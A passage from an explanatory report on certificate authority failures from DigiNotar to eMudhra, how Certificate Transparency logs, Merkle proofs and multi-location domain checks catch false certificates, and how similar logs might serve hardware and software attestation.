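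The intruder had controlled all eight CA servers, which also held the logs, and had deleted or altered some of the records. Investigators could therefore treat a suspicious entry as a possible sign of misuse, but they could not rule out misuse when they found no such entries. They also thought that the CA software could have produced false certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as real ones. Nobody could reliably list which certificates to revoke, so all the certificates from the affected authorities had to be revoked. Measured boot keeps its record in special registers to prevent an intruder from editing it.

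DigiNotar had passed its audits. PricewaterhouseCoopers had certified it under ETSI TS 101 456, a European standard for authorities that issue legally binding signatures. According to Prins, another security firm also regularly tested and audited DigiNotar's systems. These reviews did not lead DigiNotar to replace a weak shared password or install the missing antivirus software.

Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days. The Dutch state put its own director in charge of operations on 3 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. But Dutch agencies still depended on its certificates, and Microsoft delayed its blocking update in the Netherlands at the government's request to give them time to switch. This left Dutch Windows users exposed for longer than others.

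### Partners who issued for Comodo and Symantec

Fox-IT found a phrase in one of the intruder's scripts that had also turned up after an attack on Comodo, a much larger CA, in March 2011. Comodo let some resellers check customers' identities and approve certificates. On 15 March an attacker took over the account of one reseller in southern Europe and obtained nine certificates for sites that included Google, Yahoo, Skype and Mozilla's add-on store.

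Comodo noticed within hours, revoked the certificates and told the browser makers, which blocked them in software updates over the following week. The attacker had not touched Comodo's keys or central systems. But a browser cannot tell whether the CA or a reseller did the checking, because the certificate looks the same either way and the chain of signatures does not mention the reseller. Everyone who trusted Comodo therefore also relied on the password of a small firm they had never heard of. Comodo began reviewing its resellers' work before issuing certificates, and the browser makers kept its roots in their trusted lists.

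Symantec's partners caused a problem that lasted for years. Symantec had bought VeriSign's certificate business in 2010, and by early 2015 its brands accounted for more than 30% of the valid certificates on the web. That September, Google found a certificate for google.com in the public logs of Certificate Transparency (CT), which the next section describes. Google had not requested the certificate. Symantec said that its employees had issued it as a test. The company dismissed them and reported 23 such certificates. After Google pointed to others, Symantec found 164 more for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. From June 2016, Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates in CT.

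In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who runs a certificate-monitoring service, found further suspicious Symantec certificates in the logs. Investigating them led to CrossCert, a South Korean company that could approve certificates on Symantec's behalf, and then to three other partners with similar powers. Symantec identified 127 certificates that broke the rules. In March 2017 Google's Chrome team said at least 30,000 certificates were affected, and proposed to accept Symantec's certificates for shorter and shorter periods.

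Symantec called Google's statements "exaggerated and misleading". It said that only 127 certificates were faulty and that they had harmed no consumers. It also objected that it had already ended the partner programme, and that Google was singling it out when other CAs had made mistakes too. It warned of disruption for its customers.

Symantec counted certificates with a known fault, while Google counted those that the partners had approved without adequate supervision, most of which probably named the right website owner. Symantec was right that nobody had shown an attack on users, but Google's count is the better measure of how far a browser could rely on Symantec. A certificate is supposed to prove that somebody competent checked who owned the website, and Symantec could not show this for the 30,000 certificates Google counted.

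The final plan removed Symantec's old roots in stages:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2017 | DigiCert, a competitor, completes its purchase of the business for $950 million and a stake in DigiCert |
| December 2017 | New certificates under Symantec's brands come from DigiCert's systems |
| April 2018 | Chrome 66 rejects Symantec certificates issued before June 2016 |
| October 2018 | Chrome 70 rejects all certificates from the old systems |

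Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, but took 19 months from Google's first proposal to finish removing trust in Symantec. Removing it abruptly would have broken a large part of the web, so users had to keep accepting certificates from systems that Google had already judged unreliable.

### Deceit at WoSign and StartCom

DigiNotar, Comodo and Symantec were careless or unlucky. WoSign, a Chinese CA, deceived the browser makers on purpose.

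The deception concerned SHA-1, a hash function older than SHA-256. Cryptographers expected that someone would soon be able to produce two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, which could let an attacker transfer a CA's signature from a harmless certificate to a false one. Browser makers and CAs had therefore agreed that no CA would issue SHA-1 certificates after 1 January 2016. WoSign kept issuing them in 2016 to customers whose old equipment could not handle anything newer, and dated them December 2015. The CA that signs a certificate also sets its date, so these certificates passed the browsers' checks.

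Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, investigated with volunteers on a public mailing list. They noticed that about 60 SHA-1 certificates were dated the same Sunday in December, far more than WoSign normally issued on a Sunday. They also established that WoSign had bought StartCom, an Israeli CA, in 2015. WoSign had not reported the change of ownership, although Mozilla's rules required it to, and at first disputed it. At least one backdated certificate was issued under StartCom's name. A relying party that asked for certificates from both companies to get two independent opinions would have been relying on a single owner.

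WoSign had also made careless mistakes. In 2015 a man who controlled a single address under one of GitHub's domains obtained a WoSign certificate that covered the domain itself. He reported the flaw to WoSign, which did not tell Mozilla.

In October 2016 Mozilla and Google announced that they would reject any certificate from WoSign or StartCom dated after 21 October. WoSign could evade this rule by backdating certificates, as it had done before, so Mozilla warned that it would remove the roots at once if it caught any more backdating. Mozilla and Google later removed the roots entirely, and StartCom stopped issuing certificates at the start of 2018. Mozilla also announced that it would no longer accept audits by the Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young, which had audited WoSign.

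In the earlier inequality, WoSign's gain from cheating was a few dozen sales, and its loss was its access to the world's browsers. Because the loss was so much larger than the gain, WoSign probably thought the chance of discovery was close to zero.

### False facts and fooled employees

An honest and competent authority can still be tricked. In April 2026 an intruder used a malicious screensaver file to get into the internal systems of DigiCert, the company that had taken over Symantec's certificates. According to Risky Bulletin's *DigiCert hacked with a malicious screensaver file*, the intruder stole 27 code-signing certificates and later used them to sign malware. A Windows screensaver file is an ordinary program, so it can do anything the person who opens it is allowed to do.

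A code-signing certificate binds a software publisher's name to a key, so that a computer can check who signed a program before running it. Malware with a valid signature looks like the work of a legitimate company and sets off fewer warnings. Neither the DigiCert intruder nor the person who attacked Comodo's reseller needed the certificate authority's root keys. Attackers target the employees and tools that can request signatures, which are usually easier to reach than the key. The browsers' logging rules cover only website certificates, so outsiders had no complete public list of code-signing certificates to search.

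A few months later, attackers obtained false certificates without deceiving or breaking into any CA. Before it issues an ordinary website certificate, a CA asks the applicant to prove control of the domain, for instance by adding a number chosen by the CA to the domain's records in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. This shows the CA that the applicant can change the records, but not that the applicant is the domain's rightful owner.

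*Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (Google, 6 October 2026) describes how attackers compromised the country-code domains of Ghana (.gh), Sierra Leone (.sl) and American Samoa (.as), putting every name with those endings at risk. The attackers altered DNS records and then obtained certificates for several Google domains and for other organisations. Google saw no reason to think the CAs had done anything wrong. The CAs had asked for proof of control, and the attackers controlled the domains at the time.

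The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) reports that attackers obtained 12 certificates for Google and YouTube domains. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* counts 32 certificates in total, based on the public logs. Chrome blocked the certificates for Google's domains, and the CAs revoked them. Google then searched the logs for false certificates for other organisations' domains and blocked those too.

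Google advised domain owners to watch the logs and to publish restrictive CAA records, which are DNS entries that name the only CAs allowed to issue certificates for a domain. Watching the logs would have revealed this attack. CAA records would have been less reliable, because an attacker who can rewrite a domain's DNS records may be able to rewrite its CAA record too. They are better suited to stopping a CA from issuing a certificate by mistake or to the wrong customer.

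The domain registries were also trust roots, although they are not usually called that and browsers don't keep lists of approved ones. A CA can follow its procedure correctly and still sign a false certificate if the registry it relies on fails. Similarly, the verifier of an attestation can reach the wrong conclusion if someone has tampered with the reference values it compares with the quote.

### Weak keys at eMudhra

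On 17 October 2026 a researcher called Wayne told the root programmes of the major browser and operating-system makers that he had the private keys of eight intermediate certificates belonging to eMudhra, an Indian CA. To prove it, he used each key to sign the message "We have a problem here". He had worked out the private keys from the public certificates, without breaking into eMudhra.

eMudhra's keys should have been random 384-bit numbers, which are far too large to guess. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust*, checked the certificates independently and found that all eight keys were tiny numbers that a laptop could recover in less than a second. The certificates were otherwise correct, so a check of their format would not have revealed the problem. Six of the keys were for issuing website certificates and two were for issuing code-signing certificates. All eight had existed since April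 2025.

According to Mozilla's timeline in Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, the report arrived at 20:06 UTC, and by 22:59 Mozilla had blocked the eight intermediates in Firefox through a central list that takes effect without an update or restart. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) describes a similar block in Chrome that identifies keys rather than individual certificates, so any other certificate with the same key also fails. On 20 October Mozilla made the matter public and removed the eMudhra root above these intermediates from its root list, which many other software projects copy.

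How well a user was protected depended on the software:

| Software | Would it have accepted a forged website certificate before 17 October? | Block in place |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | No, because it requires an entry in the CT logs | 17 October |
| Firefox | No, for the same reason | 17 October |
| Apple devices | No in Safari, for the same reason | 19 October |
| Microsoft platforms | No in Edge, for the same reason | 20 October |
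| Command-line tools, programming languages, package managers, many devices | Yes, in most cases | When the user installs an update, from about 20 October |

The dates come from *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website about the incident. The logs contain no certificates issued under these intermediates between April 2025 and the discovery. The browsers would have rejected an unlogged certificate, so any forgery that worked against them would have appeared in the logs. Their users were therefore safe for the whole period, even though a CA the browsers trusted had effectively published its keys.

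Software in the last row had neither protection. Helme explains that such programs usually trust a file of root certificates on the disk, and by default check neither the logs nor whether a CA has revoked a certificate. eMudhra revoked the intermediates within 14 hours, but that did not protect these programs. They include the automated build servers that download components and assemble finished software, so the builder of an image like the hospital's could have been exposed even if everyone at the hospital used a safe browser. The intermediates were due to remain valid until 2040, and forgotten devices may keep accepting them for years.

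The company's chairman, V. Srinivasan, said that the flaw had caused no compromises or data breaches, but the evidence doesn't establish that. Anyone could have worked out the keys on their own computer, leaving no trace at eMudhra, and then attacked software that ignores the logs. The absence of log entries is also irrelevant to the two code-signing keys, since nobody has to log code-signing certificates.

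In May 2025 a second CA, Sectigo (called Comodo until 2018), also signed certificates for all eight keys. This practice, known as cross-signing, lets a new authority's certificates work on older devices that trust only an established root. A browser or program needs only one valid path to a root it trusts, so the second signature gave programs another way to accept the keys, unlike a 2-of-2 scheme, which would require both signatures. A program that still trusts the old Sectigo root would keep accepting the weak intermediates after the removal of eMudhra's root. Sectigo's signature showed that eMudhra had submitted these keys, but not how it had made them.

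#### What went wrong

A CA creates important keys inside a hardware security module during a key ceremony, a scripted procedure performed before witnesses. *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026) reproduces two partial explanations that eMudhra gave in public. According to eMudhra, the ceremony on 30 April 2025 first produced proper keys. eMudhra intended to send these to data centres in the United States and Europe, for customers who wanted their data kept there, so it added a rehearsal in which the script encrypted each key for transport, decrypted it and loaded it back into the module. Afterwards the module held two keys under the same label for each authority. The staff issued the certificates for the reloaded keys, which were the weak ones.

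eMudhra has not yet explained why the rehearsal turned a strong key into a tiny one. It has hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate, and Mozilla's public file on the case, Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026), was still open on 10 November. Hochstein points out that the data-location requirement and the rehearsal were both meant to make the system safer, and that each added a step in which something could fail.

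Sectigo had already warned eMudhra on 3 June 2025 that the revocation lists for the same six new website intermediates had invalid signatures. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2025), the public record of that incident, shows that eMudhra's email filter quarantined the message and that the company acted only after a second one arrived on 5 June. eMudhra reported that an employee had used the wrong key in a manual process. It signed the lists again and promised automatic checks that each signature matched its certificate. Mozilla closed the case in July.

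In hindsight, the module holding two different keys under each label would explain the signatures from the wrong key. The first lists were probably signed with the strong keys and the corrected ones with the weak keys, although eMudhra's explanations do not establish this. The new automatic check could not have caught the weak keys, because a signature made with a weak key matches the certificate for that key. A separate file, also titled *eMudhra* (2025), records that the company was late in disclosing an issuing certificate it had generated on the day of the ceremony. Neither file led anyone to test the keys.

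Two independent audits also missed the flaw, according to eMudhra's own statement, reported in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026). An auditor at a ceremony can confirm that witnesses attended and that staff followed the script, but here the script itself was wrong. Nobody ran a simple automated test of the finished certificates, which would have revealed the flawed keys on the first day.

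On 22 October eMudhra announced that it would leave the global website certificate business, which it said brought in 1% of its revenue. In early November the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) set a restriction on eMudhra's one remaining root as well. Google's team had asked how eMudhra handled its other keys and found the answers unconvincing. The restriction depends on when a public log first timestamped a certificate, so Chrome doesn't have to rely on the CA's own date, as it had to with WoSign.

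### Who noticed, and who could act

At DigiNotar, Symantec, WoSign and eMudhra, outsiders found the decisive evidence. One was an ordinary Gmail user, one ran a monitoring service, some were volunteers on a mailing list, and one appears in the public record only under a first name. They could find it without the authority's permission because part of the authority's work was open to inspection, such as a certificate shown to a browser, an entry in a log or a public key.

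The record probably overstates how often outsiders are the first to find a CA's faults. A CA that finds a fault and quietly repairs it leaves no public case to count, and DigiNotar would have left none if its clean-up in July had been complete. Comodo did catch its attacker within hours. Still, four authorities failed to find or admit their own faults, some for more than a year. DigiNotar, WoSign and eMudhra also passed audits while the weakness or misconduct was present.

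These cases also allow a rough check on the failure rate assumed in the earlier arithmetic. Seven authorities in this section failed between 2011 and 2026. If browsers trusted about 100 authorities throughout those 16 years, that is 7 failures in 1,600 authority-years, or 0.4% a year, about four times the assumed rate. The true rate must be higher because the count leaves out several smaller cases. However, not every failure led to an attack on users, and nobody has shown that one occurred through Symantec, WoSign or eMudhra.

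When outsiders did find a problem, they reported it to the root programmes, the most important of which are run by Mozilla, Google, Apple and Microsoft. A CA that wants its root included must undergo yearly audits, follow technical rules that CAs and browser makers have agreed, and report its own mistakes, usually in Mozilla's public bug tracker. If it falls short, a programme can require it to log all its certificates, block a single intermediate, refuse certificates issued after a certain date, or remove the root. The programmes have this power because they write the list of roots that the browser consults, not because any law grants it.

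The sceptic's objection to auditors also applies to root programmes, since Chrome's users rely on Google to choose its CAs well. But unlike a CA, a root programme works largely in public, so anyone can read the evidence and challenge its decisions. It also has less reason to protect a bad CA, whose fees it doesn't receive, than to protect the people who use its browser.

Several programmes also judge each CA separately. Website owners want certificates that work in every major browser, so a CA that loses the approval of one large programme loses most of its customers. Any one of them can therefore force a CA out, which is useful if the other three are slow or under pressure, but also lets a single company ruin a CA unfairly. Google has run its own CA since 2017, so it was competing with Symantec when it proposed restricting Symantec's certificates. Mozilla, which had no CA business, examined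 the evidence separately and also decided to remove Symantec's roots, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the outcome.

Removal is quick only if few people depend on the authority. Mozilla removed the eMudhra root from its list within three days of the report, and even then, people complained to Mozilla that two Indian government sites would no longer load. Removing Symantec took 19 months. Root programmes are likely to be more patient with a CA that has a third of the market than with one that has a hundredth, although the larger CA's failure would endanger far more people.

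Chip vendors are in an even stronger position than Symantec was. A website that loses its CA can buy a certificate from another CA and install it on the same server the same day. The owner of an Intel processor has no such alternative, so if a relying party stopped accepting Intel's root, every Intel machine would fail that party's attestation check at once.

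## What public logs and repeated checks have caught on the web

Google found Symantec's test certificate for google.com in Certificate Transparency (CT) logs, and the same logs later showed how many certificates the registry hijackers had obtained. MDN's *Certificate Transparency* dates the system to 2013 and traces it to the DigiNotar break-in and other CA failures of that period. Each log is a public list of certificates. Its operator can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones without leaving evidence.

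### From submission to receipt

A CA that wants browsers to accept a certificate goes through these steps:

1. The CA checks that the applicant controls the domain and creates a precertificate. This has the same contents as the planned certificate, plus a marker that makes browsers reject it.
2. The CA sends the precertificate to several logs.
3. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, a receipt in which the operator promises to add the entry within a fixed time, usually 24 hours.
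4. The CA copies the receipts into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the website.
5. The browser accepts the certificate only if it has receipts from enough logs that the browser recognises. Chrome, Safari and Firefox require at least two.

The precertificate is necessary because the final certificate must contain the logs' receipts, so the CA cannot finish it until the logs return them. transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency* describes the precertificate as breaking a deadlock.

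A receipt is weaker than proof that the entry is in the log. The blog Educated Guesswork explains that browsers accept receipts because CAs issue certificates within minutes or even seconds, and a website whose certificate has just expired can't stay offline for a day while a log adds the new one. The browser could ask the log for proof later, but Cloudflare's *Keeping the Internet fast and secure* (2025) points out that this would tell the log's operator which sites the person visits. So the browser relies on the operator's promise to add the entry, and other people check whether the operator did.

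### A tree of eight certificates

They can check cheaply because the log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, in which every node is a hash of the two nodes below it. Here is a log with eight certificates, c0 to c7:

```
                  root
              /          \
         h0123            h4567
        /     \          /     \
      h01     h23      h45     h67
     /  \    /  \     /  \    /  \
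    h0  h1  h2  h3   h4  h5  h6  h7
```

The bottom row holds the hash of each certificate, for example h5 = H(0 ‖ c5). Each node above is the hash of two others, so h45 = H(1 ‖ h4 ‖ h5). The 0 or 1 at the start stops anyone from passing off an upper node as a certificate. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries.

Suppose a monitor, someone who watches the logs, has c5 and the signed root and wants to know whether c5 is in the tree. The log sends an inclusion proof of three hashes: h4, h67 and h0123. The monitor then does the following:

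1. Hash c5 to get h5.
2. Combine h4 and h5 to get h45.
3. Combine h45 and h67 to get h4567.
4. Combine h0123 and h4567, and compare the result with the signed root.

If the two match, c5 is in the tree, because a different certificate would have produced a different root. The monitor did not need the other seven certificates. The proof takes 96 bytes with SHA-256, and each doubling of the log adds one hash, so a tree of 4.3 billion certificates needs 32 hashes, or 1,024 bytes.

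A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the monitor saved the root, H(1 ‖ h0123 ‖ h45), when the log held six certificates, c0 to c5. The log now holds eight and sends h0123, h45 and h67. The monitor rebuilds the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all three. If both match, the first six certificates are still there in the same order. Deleting c2 would have changed h0123, so the operator could no longer reproduce the old root.

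Neither proof shows that c5 went to the rightful owner of the domain. Logs accept false certificates too, so CT does not stop a CA from issuing one. But an attacker who wants browsers to accept a false certificate must publish it in a log, where someone can notice it and act.

To keep the certificate secret, the attacker would need the CA to sign it and two log operators to issue receipts for it but leave it out of their logs. If each of the three had an independent 1% chance of cooperating, the chance that all three would cooperate would be one in a million. But DigiCert, Sectigo, Google and Let's Encrypt all run both CAs and logs. Chrome requires the two receipts to come from different log operators, but one of them may also be the CA. The attacker would then need only two organisations to cooperate, which raises the chance to one in ten thousand.

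### How well the logs and monitors work

In June 2025, public logs held about 2.1 billion unexpired certificates, and CAs were issuing around 444,000 an hour, according to counts cited in *Merkle Tree Certificates*, a draft internet standard (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Operators split logs by expiry date to keep them from growing forever. Each log typically covers certificates that expire within one six-month period, according to agwa.name's *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*.

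In early 2025, only about half a dozen operators ran the logs that Chrome accepted: Google, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Sectigo, Let's Encrypt and the Chinese company TrustAsia. Writing for the Chrome team, DeBlasio (2026) says in *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like* that finding enough logging capacity has been hard for years because operators get little in return.

The logs themselves also fail. In 2016 Google's Aviator log missed its 24-hour deadline by about two hours under heavy load. In 2020 an intruder exploited a flaw in server-management software and may have reached the signing key of a DigiCert log. A year later, one wrong bit in an entry of another DigiCert log caused a mismatch between the log's contents and its signed root. DigiCert could not repair the log because the design prevents operators from rewriting signed history. Browser makers stopped accepting new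 entries from all three logs. The web kept working because other logs were available.

Website owners usually rely on monitoring services to search the logs. Bingyu Li and colleagues tested five such services in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (2019), using about 3 million certificates from 6,000 popular websites. None could guarantee a complete list of a domain's certificates, and for some domains even the five lists combined were probably incomplete. Owners could hardly search the logs themselves, because that meant processing about 28 gigabytes a day. The figures are old, but the volume of certificates has grown since.

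Monitoring works when somebody sets it up well. In 2016 Facebook's monitor found two certificates for subdomains of fb.com that its security team had not approved. A hosting supplier had obtained them for another Facebook team, and Facebook had them revoked within hours.

In 2023 someone intercepted encrypted connections to the servers of jabber.ru, a Russian messaging service, at two hosting companies, Hetzner and Linode, using valid certificates from Let's Encrypt. The first of these certificates had been in the public logs since April, but the operators discovered the attack only in October, when the attacker let a certificate expire and a warning appeared. With automatic alerts for new certificates in the logs, they could have found out six months earlier.

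### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare speeds up and protects a large share of the world's websites. For a year and a half, it overlooked false certificates for one of its own best-known addresses, even though it runs CT logs and alerts its customers to unexpected certificates.

Millions of devices use Cloudflare's DNS resolver, at the address 1.1.1.1, to find websites. Anyone who could impersonate it might read those requests and send people to the wrong servers. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian CA, issued 12 certificates for the address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina revoked five of them within 33 minutes. The other seven stayed valid for nine days to more than three months.

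On 1 September 2025, someone posted about the certificates on the forum Hacker News. Cloudflare then received two reports through its programme for security researchers but misjudged both. It began investigating on 3 September, after a message on a public mailing list. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last three the next morning.

Fina said that it had entered the wrong address while testing its systems, that the private keys had never left its control, and that it had destroyed them. Cloudflare could not verify this but found no sign of an attack. The danger was limited because Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android did not include Fina's root, although Microsoft did.

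Cloudflare had missed the certificates because its alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses. It had also left alerting off for some of its domains because it had too many names and certificates for its staff to review every alert. Cloudflare has far more expertise than most website owners, yet it was people outside the company who noticed the certificates.

Even that depended on luck, because most programs that send encrypted requests to a DNS resolver don't require log receipts. Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs and they would have worked just as well.

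### Forked logs and software that doesn't check

A Merkle tree exposes a rewritten history only to someone who can compare two roots. A dishonest operator could keep two trees, showing the victim the one with the false certificate and everyone else the one without it. Each tree would pass its own inclusion and consistency checks. If the victim and a monitor compared their signed roots, they would have proof of fraud, because an honest log never signs two different roots for the same number of entries. But ordinary browsers usually don't check the root.

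Laurie, one of CT's designers, notes that anyone with a receipt can later demand an inclusion proof, and that a log that can't supply one has not operated correctly. Chrome does this for a small sample of the receipts it sees, sending Google only part of each hash so that Google can't easily tell which site the person visited. Independent witnesses who co-sign each root, as a later section explains, make a second tree harder to hide. There is no public record of an attack through a forked log, but so few people compare roots that this is only weak evidence that none has happened.

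The larger gap is software that ignores CT, including the command-line tools and build servers exposed to eMudhra's weak keys. Tong (2026), in *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple's CT Policy*, notes that Chrome and Firefox also stop enforcing CT when their list of accepted logs is more than 70 days old. This exception keeps an old browser from rejecting good certificates because they were recorded in logs missing from its list. But an attacker who could block a victim's browser updates for ten weeks could turn off the protection.

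### Checking a domain from several places

Logs expose a false certificate only after a certificate authority (CA) has issued it. CAs have also made one kind of false certificate harder to obtain by checking from several places that the applicant controls the domain.

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. Networks mostly accept each other's announcements without verifying them. If an attacker's network announces a victim's address, some of the internet will send the victim's traffic to the attacker. A CA in that part of the internet will then look for its test number on the attacker's server, find it there, and issue a certificate.

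Henry Birge-Lee and colleagues at Princeton showed in *Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP* (2018) that an attacker can obtain a certificate for a domain by diverting its traffic. They tested this on domains they owned and obtained certificates from five of the largest CAs. In February 2022 thieves used the method on a server of the South Korean company Kakao. They used the resulting certificate to send altered code to users of KLAYswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, and stole about $1.9 million.

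A diversion often affects only part of the internet, so a CA that checks from several distant places has a good chance of getting conflicting answers. Let's Encrypt began doing this in February 2020. Google pressed for better domain checks in a published reform plan, and the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on rules, required checks from several places starting in March 2025. At first a CA had to repeat each check from at least two remote locations but could ignore the results. Since September 2025 it has had to refuse a certificate if too few locations agree. The minimum number of locations rose to three in March 2026 and four in June, and will reach five on 15 December. A certificate will then need agreement from four of the five, in addition to the CA's own check.

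Grace Cimaszewski and colleagues measured the effect of using several checks at Let's Encrypt in *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?* (2023), using simulations based on about a million certificates. For the median domain, a single check would withstand diversions by 76% of the networks that might attack it. The several checks that Let's Encrypt used at the time raised this to 88%.

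The proportion of networks that could succeed fell by half, from 24% to 12%. Let's Encrypt was then using its own check and three remote ones, and at least two of the remote checks had to agree with its own. If each location independently had a 24% chance of being fooled, the k-of-n formula would give a risk of about 3.5%. The measured risk was more than three times as high, probably because the remote checks all ran in one company's cloud and shared many routes. Cimaszewski and colleagues calculated that adding two locations in other companies' clouds and a rule that all locations must agree would bring the figure for safe domains above 99%.

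Checking a domain from more locations doesn't help if they all receive the same false answer. In the registry hijacks of 2026, the altered records looked the same from everywhere. The interception at jabber.ru took place so close to the servers that every route passed through it. Let's Encrypt still issued the certificates, although it had been checking from several locations for three years by then.

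### Merkle Tree Certificates

CT will soon change because of quantum computers. A large enough one could work out a CA's private key from its public key, and signatures that would resist this are much bigger. A signature under ML-DSA-44, one of the new standards, takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common type today. Opening a secure website typically involves five signatures, two of them on log receipts, and two public keys. Let's Encrypt calculates that replacing them all would take well over 10 kilobytes per connection, which would slow the web and make some connections fail.

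Merkle Tree Certificates avoid most of this by reversing the order of events. Today a CA sends a certificate to other people's logs. Under the new design, the CA adds an entry to its own public log and signs the tree, so one signature covers many certificates. Other organisations, called cosigners, check that entries have only been added to the log and sign it too. Some cosigners, called mirrors, also keep a full copy of the log.

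Benjamin and colleagues describe two forms of certificate. A standalone certificate contains an inclusion proof and signatures from the CA and the cosigners, and it works as soon as the CA has collected the signatures. A landmark-relative certificate contains only the inclusion proof, and it works if the browser has already received the matching hash in a background update. If a CA issued 4.4 million certificates an hour and published a new landmark every hour, each proof would contain 23 hashes and take up 736 bytes, less than a third the size of one ML-DSA-44 signature.

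The browser no longer has to accept a promise that a log will add the certificate later. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) overstates the protection when it says it is "impossible to issue a certificate without including it in a public tree", because a dishonest CA could show different trees to different people or refuse to publish some entries. Benjamin and colleagues therefore advise browsers to require cosigners as well. They also allow software that doesn't need transparency to check only the CA's signature, so the gap outside browsers is likely to remain.

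For standalone certificates, Chrome plans to require signatures from the CA and from one mirror run by a different organisation. For landmark-relative certificates, Google's servers will check that other organisations have mirrored the log before sending the hashes to browsers. Chrome's users then rely on Google to do this check properly, as they already rely on it to choose CAs. Apple has chosen a stricter policy, with three cosignatures and certificates that last seven days, according to Ivezic (2026), in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*.

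DeBlasio writes that Chrome will at first expect each CA to run a mirror that all other CAs can use, to ease the shortage of log capacity. Google is also considering public records of domain checks, which anyone could verify, and continuous outside monitoring in place of yearly audits. DigiNotar and eMudhra both passed audits that missed serious faults, so continuous monitoring could be a large improvement.

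Shorter certificate lifetimes also leave less time to notice a false certificate. For the test phase, *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026) requires log entries to stay available for at least 14 days after a certificate expires. A seven-day certificate could therefore disappear from the log three weeks after it was issued, whereas Fina's first certificate went unnoticed for 18 months. However, an attacker would have only a week to use a seven-day certificate.

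As of early December 2026, the new certificates are not in general use, but Chrome has tested them with Cloudflare on real traffic. Every certificate in the trial matched an ordinary one from an established CA, so Chrome did not have to trust Cloudflare to check domains. Chrome plans to accept the first public ones in early 2027 from organisations that already run CT logs, and to admit other CAs from the third quarter. Let's Encrypt (2026) has received more than €1 million from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency to build its version.

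The work has sped up since 2 December, when US agencies said they had received disclosures of weaknesses in some current cryptography. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reports that Cloudflare moved its deadline for the upgrade from 2029 to the end of 2027. Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue the new certificates by March but still needs Chrome's approval. Stephanie's *Google Chrome sets March 15 deadline for major cryptographic overhaul* (2026) reports that Chrome will stop trusting P-256 CA keys, a common type, on 15 March 2027.

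Zorz (2026), in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*, reports Cloudflare's argument that a few dominant CAs issue most of the web's certificates and that the failure of one would have widespread effects. Another large CA would reduce that danger, but Cloudflare already runs logs and handles traffic for millions of sites, so many website owners would depend on it for certificates as well. Feisty Duck's *Web PKI Reimagined with Merkle Tree Certificates* raises the separate concern that the web will have to run two complicated issuing systems side by side.

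### Logs for chips and models

Much of CT's machinery would also work for attestation. The builder of the hospital's software image could log the measurement of every version, and the hospital's verifier could reject any image without an inclusion proof. Apple already does something similar for the servers that handle its customers' AI requests. A builder who wanted to give one hospital an image with a back door would have to publish that image's measurement, and researchers could ask for the matching source code. Chip vendors could also log their reference values and key certificates. Independent timestamps would make it harder to backdate an entry, as WoSign backdated its certificates.

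False entries would be harder to notice in a log of Intel's attestation keys than in the web's certificate logs. Google recognised Symantec's certificate as false because it knows which certificates it has requested for its own domains, whereas no customer knows which processors Intel has made. If a thief used Intel's signing key to certify a false attestation key, the log would show one more processor among millions, and nobody outside Intel would have reason to question it. Intel could compare the log with its production records, but that doesn't help a customer who suspects Intel. Outsiders could check only for crude errors, such as two different keys for one serial number.

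Software images are easier for outsiders to check, as long as the build is reproducible. Volunteers might rebuild widely used images and compare the measurements with the log, but a hospital with its own custom image would probably have to pay someone to do this.

For capability attestations, a log could prevent an evaluator from showing one report to a regulator and another to customers, or from quietly withdrawing an embarrassing one. A developer would quickly object to a false report that its model was dangerous, but it has no such reason to object to a false report that the model is safe. The people put at risk by that report would have to repeat the tests to detect the error, whereas a website's owner can recognise a false certificate from its log entry.

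Repeating a check from several places would also help less with hardware than it does on the web. Three verifiers that question the same server will receive quotes from the same chip, so an attacker with a stolen vendor key would fool all of them. Comparing their results could still expose a single verifier that accepted outdated firmware or took a bribe.

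## Laboratory tests of hardware attestation

An attacker with the signing key from one genuine Intel or AMD processor can sometimes fool every verifier at once without the vendor's root key, because the vendor has already certified the signing key. Researchers have extracted such keys several times since 2018, and in 2025 they did it with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

### Keys recovered before 2025

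In 2018 Jo Van Bulck and colleagues published Foreshadow, a software attack that recovered the attestation key from an Intel processor with SGX. To protect owners' privacy, Intel's signatures at the time hid which processor had made them, so a relying party could not pick out quotes from a compromised machine. Intel updated the processors' microcode, issued new attestation keys to updated machines, and had verifiers treat older versions as out of date. In 2020 another team extracted keys from fully updated machines, and Intel had to repeat these steps.

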